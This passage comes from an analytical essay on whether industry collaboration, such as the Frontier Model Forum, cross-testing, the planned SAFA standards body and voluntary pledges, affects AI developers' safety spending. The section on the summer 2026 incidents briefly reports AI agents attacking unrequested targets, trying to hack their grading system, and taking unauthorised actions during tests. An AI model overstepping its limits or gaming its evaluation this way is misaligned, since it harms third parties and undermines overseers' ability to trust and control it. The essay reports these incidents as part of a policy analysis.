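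By November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had quoted antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. Their answers are anonymous, which makes them a poor measure of opinion in the profession. Mondaq reported that the Justice Department was also considering new guidance.

One of the experts would prefer the government to regulate AI development directly, because the major developers have shown that they lack the incentive to keep it safe. If a law required every developer to wait until its model passed certain tests, the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other to slow down. They could still test for longer than the law required, unless they agreed to stop at the minimum, as the German carmakers did.

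## What AI developers have done together, and what their safety spending shows

AI developers' safety agreements are looser than the carmakers' were. Under them, a company mostly provides information, gives access to its models or makes a public promise, and none of the published agreements sets how much it should spend on safety. The developers therefore pool results but don't budget jointly, and a company could shrink its safety team after joining without breaking any of these agreements.

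### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on safety research and common standards for the most capable AI models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members pay for the Forum's staff and send their own researchers to its working groups.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share three kinds of information: flaws that attackers could exploit, attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The announcement mentioned no minimum amount of sharing and no penalty for withholding information. In Gordon and colleagues' model, firms that are free to withhold information share nothing, but AI developers also have the industry's reputation to protect. That gives them more reason to share a warning about biological weapons than a fix that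 would only spare a rival some embarrassment over its chatbot. Outsiders can't see how much the members share, so they can't estimate a spillover rate from the agreement.

The Forum also started an AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million from its four founders and several philanthropists. The fund pays independent researchers, so it resembles a jointly financed laboratory more than an exchange of findings. It is too small to have much effect on its founders' own budgets. SEMATECH, the semiconductor consortium, spent about 20 times as much every year. Even if each dollar of the initial money had replaced a dollar of research at every founder, each would have saved only about $10 million.

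### Tests of each other's models

For the 2025 tests, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to supply model access and staff time, and both turned off some of the safeguards used in their public products. Neither company was obliged to test again. Access between competitors can also end for commercial reasons. In August 2025, the month the companies published their results, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

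In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Each company would let the other send requests to its commercial models to look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Neither would keep data from the other's models. By early December, it was unclear whether they had signed.

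The published terms of this contract set no minimum amount of testing, so a company could give its rival access to its own models, hardly test the rival's, and still comply. A company also has little incentive to test, because the faults it finds are in a competitor's models. It may learn something about its own models from the testing, but a rule against keeping data limits how much.

If companies may publish what they find when they test each other's models, each has a commercial reason to search hard for a rival's faults, and the rival has a reason to fix them first. Each company might then do more testing of its own before handing over a model. If the results stay private, the tests are closer to a free service, and the company receiving them can more easily cut its own testing.

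### The planned standards authority

Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in July 2026. In September, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been discussing safety with Google and Anthropic since Hassabis's proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. The companies initially wanted federal oversight. According to 李, a draft White House order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

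The companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). As of early December, the companies do not appear to have launched it.

Members would probably have to report safety incidents and submit to accredited auditors. SAFA would also set practical benchmarks for the safety promises that the three companies have already made, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Stan reports that the plan doesn't yet set out any enforcement powers, so it is unknown what would happen to a member that missed a benchmark. The comparison with FINRA overstates SAFA's likely power over its members. American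 law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. No such law would require developers to belong to SAFA, so a developer facing a serious penalty could leave.

The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some of its members think the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lacks the resources to test models this complex. A shared testing laboratory would be the closest AI developers have come to a joint safety budget. It would also give members the best excuse to cut their own testing, since otherwise they would be paying for tests twice.

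李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products. SAFA could therefore raise its members' standards without affecting the developers whose models an attacker might prefer. 李 also quotes an unnamed person who worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubts that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public worry.

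### The White House accord and other pledges

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press described its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Meeting these would require some staff time and an auditor's fee, but they don't commit a company to any particular safety budget. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reported that there were no new laws and no real enforcement at the end of November.

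Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, have signed the Paris call for AI safety and security along with six governments. They promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta have not signed, and that it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises. In December, King Charles presented ten principles for AI that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Nvidia and others had helped develop. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant as a system of regulation.

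| | What a participant contributes | If it doesn't | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's information sharing | Reports of flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | No published penalty | Agreed in March 2025 |
| Forum's research fund | Money, over $10 million in all at the start | No published penalty | Started in October 2023 |
| 2025 cross-tests | Access to models and testers' time | The other company can stop | Finished |
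| Further cross-testing | Access to commercial models, no keeping of data | Breach of contract, penalties unknown | Unclear |
| SAFA | Probably incident reports and outside audits | Undecided | Planned |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an auditor, a board committee | Nothing enforceable | Signed in September 2026 |
| Paris call | Some outside testing, early warnings, shutdowns | Unclear | Signed, open to others |

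Only one arrangement in the table has a clear legal penalty, and it may never have been signed. Even if it was, it would cover access and data, which are easier to check than effort.

### What is known about developers' own effort

No leading developer publishes a verified total for its safety spending. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining AI risks, but this self-report includes no number. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026. That normally requires audited accounts, but these usually give a single figure for all research and development.

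In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, over four years, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the company never provided that much and repeatedly turned down the team's requests. By then, OpenAI had dissolved the team and said it was spreading the work across its other research groups.

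The best-known figure on **staff** comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained. Some of the work may have moved to people he didn't count, which is the same problem that OpenAI's explanation raises.

Testing time seems to have fallen too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, after allowing several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient, so the amount of testing may have fallen less than the time allowed for it.

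These are the most specific figures available, and all of them concern one company. OpenAI may have had more leaks than its rivals rather than made larger cuts. Its promise was also precise enough for journalists to check, whereas a promise to spend "a substantial fraction" is too vague to check.

### Whether anything changed after firms joined

Commercial pressure after the success of ChatGPT and disputes inside the company are much more likely than collaboration to explain why OpenAI's safety effort fell short. The timing could suggest a link to collaboration. OpenAI made its computing promise three weeks before it helped found the Frontier Model Forum, then failed to keep it, and the report on testing time came out within weeks of the Forum's information-sharing agreement. But the Forum's $10 million fund and working groups can hardly have replaced a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

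The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that allows a rough comparison across companies. A panel of experts grades each developer's safety practices using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. OpenAI and Anthropic published their cross-tests between the index's July and December 2025 editions.

| | Forum member | Cross-tested in 2025 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
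|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No | C− | C |
| Meta | Yes | No | D | D |
| xAI | No | No | D | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | No | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | D |

Grades rose for one of the two companies that tested each other's models and for three of the five that didn't. Meta, a Forum member, got the same grade as xAI, which wasn't a member. These grades don't suggest that collaboration raised or lowered effort, but an effect could easily fail to show up in them. They measure policies and disclosures better than budgets, and the institute changed some of its indicators between editions. The index also counts outside testing, so a collaboration could improve a company's grade even if the rest of its safety work stayed the same.

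The clearest case of one company following another came in September 2026. Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access similar to an employee's, who check whether the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

The two companies' efforts seem to be strategic complements, at least for this practice. But Altman added that slowing the most advanced models had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so the company may already have been moving that way. He was also answering a public challenge, and the two companies could have responded to each other this way without collaborating. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators by November.

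### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, during a security test. Amodei says the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the models were running without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, and that in one case an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. More than one developer had incidents in tests run by the same outside firm, so a shared tester can pass its mistakes on to several companies.

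Anthropic responded with the largest shift of staff to safety for which any developer has given numbers. Axios reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. It also assigned safeguard and security work to researchers who normally work on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could go back. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause.

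All of this comes from Anthropic's own account. If the 150 engineers stayed in their new teams for eight weeks, they did about 23 engineer-years of work. A staff count taken during those weeks would be 150 higher for these teams, but the average for the year would be only about 23 higher. Reliability and privacy work also mainly protects paying customers, so it belongs in a safety budget only under a broad definition, and some of it would have been worth doing for commercial reasons alone.

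The pause is easier to interpret because Anthropic gave something up regardless of what the engineers were doing. Measured by time before release, its own safety effort rose. Its effective safety probably rose too, if the exit criteria were demanding, but the company hasn't published results that would let outsiders check.

These incidents could account for most of the safety effort that developers added in the second half of 2026. They also made collaboration more attractive. OpenAI's talks with Google and Anthropic began that summer, and Amodei gives the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for proposing common limits. The other is that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the same time. Because safety effort and collaboration rose together, a researcher who looked only at the dates could easily conclude that one caused the other, when the incidents may have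 caused both.

### A further delay at Anthropic

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. He said no particular incident had caused the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

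Several causes besides collaboration remain possible. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones, according to Axios reporting that Ya Libnan republished. A company that might lose researchers over safety has a reason to slow down regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei also visited the Nasdaq exchange eleven days before the announcement, ahead of the expected share sale, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The sale could have encouraged or discouraged a slowdown, since investors might welcome evidence of caution or dislike a delay.

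Google, which was planning the standards body with Anthropic, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, before Amodei's announcement. These releases indicate that talks about common standards had not slowed Google's releases. This is unsurprising, since the planned standards cover tests, audits and incident reports rather than how quickly developers release models.

### Pauses that depend on rivals

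Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

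OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check that adjusting them didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Because OpenAI's condition depends on how careful a rival is, rivals that kept their safeguards would give OpenAI less reason to weaken its own. Anthropic's condition depends on how far behind the rival is, so even a very careful competitor could remove Anthropic's obligation to pause by catching up.

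If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would ever have to pause, and in a close race none would. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer would lose much less by pausing if it knew that a rival had also stopped, as in the models of mutual restraint, but no current agreement requires developers to tell each other when they stop.

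Nine months after weakening the promise, Anthropic nevertheless postponed its next model by six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", and it would use up half of a three-month lead. At least in this case, the written policy was a poor guide to what the company did. A policy states the minimum a company will do, and a company can lower that minimum while increasing its actual effort.

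The gap between the wait Anthropic imposes on itself and the one it wants the law to require gives a rough idea of how much its restraint depends on other developers. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new model that advances the frontier help develop future models, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. Some of the difference may be temporary, because he describes his company's measures as first steps. But it is what one would expect if a developer were willing to give up much more speed when its rivals had to do the same.

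A voluntary agreement might close part of this gap, but the companies seem to doubt it. Amodei argues that only a legal mandate would ensure everyone complied. On the same day as his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and for developers to prove their safeguards before each new threshold.

### Effort that comes from competing on safety

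Amodei has long argued that competition can lead AI companies to put more effort into safety, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, and it uses responsible practices to attract staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

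This claim about strategic complements comes from someone who has watched the process closely, but he has a reputation to protect and gives no figures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that candidates may name a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, so other companies could overestimate how much recruits value it. He also thinks Anthropic's own standard, the "top" that others are supposed to race towards, is far too low, and that racing towards it encourages everyone to race towards more powerful AI as well.

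The planned standards could weaken this race, because a practice attracts staff and customers only while some competitors lack it. If SAFA required embedded evaluators, developers without them would have to adopt them, but Anthropic could no longer attract recruits by being the company that has them. Anthropic would then have less reason to invent new practices of this kind, unless the standards let developers exceed the minimum and advertise that they do.

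A developer that publishes a safety method, by contrast, gives up its advantage immediately. In his account, Amodei doesn't distinguish the methods Anthropic gives away from the practices it uses to stand out, so it is hard to tell how much of the race to the top would continue if developers collaborated more closely.

### Why these records don't identify an effect

Companies chose which agreements to join, and they probably joined when they were already worried about safety. Hardly any major American developer has stayed out of every agreement, so there are few outsiders to compare with the members. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the White House accord, but opposes the standards body and hasn't signed the Paris call. Google is helping to plan the standards body but hasn't signed the Paris call either. The Chinese developers are outside most of these arrangements, but they face different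 laws, customers and supplies of computing power.

Comparing developers' safety teams before and after they collaborate could badly mislead about the effect of collaboration. Suppose a summer of incidents leads developers in a joint testing program to enlarge their safety teams by 30%, and the joint tests then let them cut the enlarged teams by 10%. The teams end up 17% larger than at the start, so the collaboration would appear to have increased them, even though it caused the cut.

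Comparing the participants with an outsider would correct the error only if the outsider had reacted to the incidents in the same way. If the outsider had no incident of its own and enlarged its team by only 10%, the participants' teams would still have grown about 6% more, and the comparison would again give the wrong sign. Even the true figure of minus 10% wouldn't show whether the participants were less safe.

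Better records would help with some of this. Developers could publish figures on their safety staff, computing power and testing time under fixed definitions, starting before SAFA opens, and let an auditor check them. 李 reports that Meta might come under SAFA's standards later, if its models reach a certain capability. Researchers could then also compare a developer's safety effort just before and just after it crossed that threshold. But they would have only a handful of companies to study, and a developer whose model had just become more dangerous would have reason to spend more on safety with or without SAFA.
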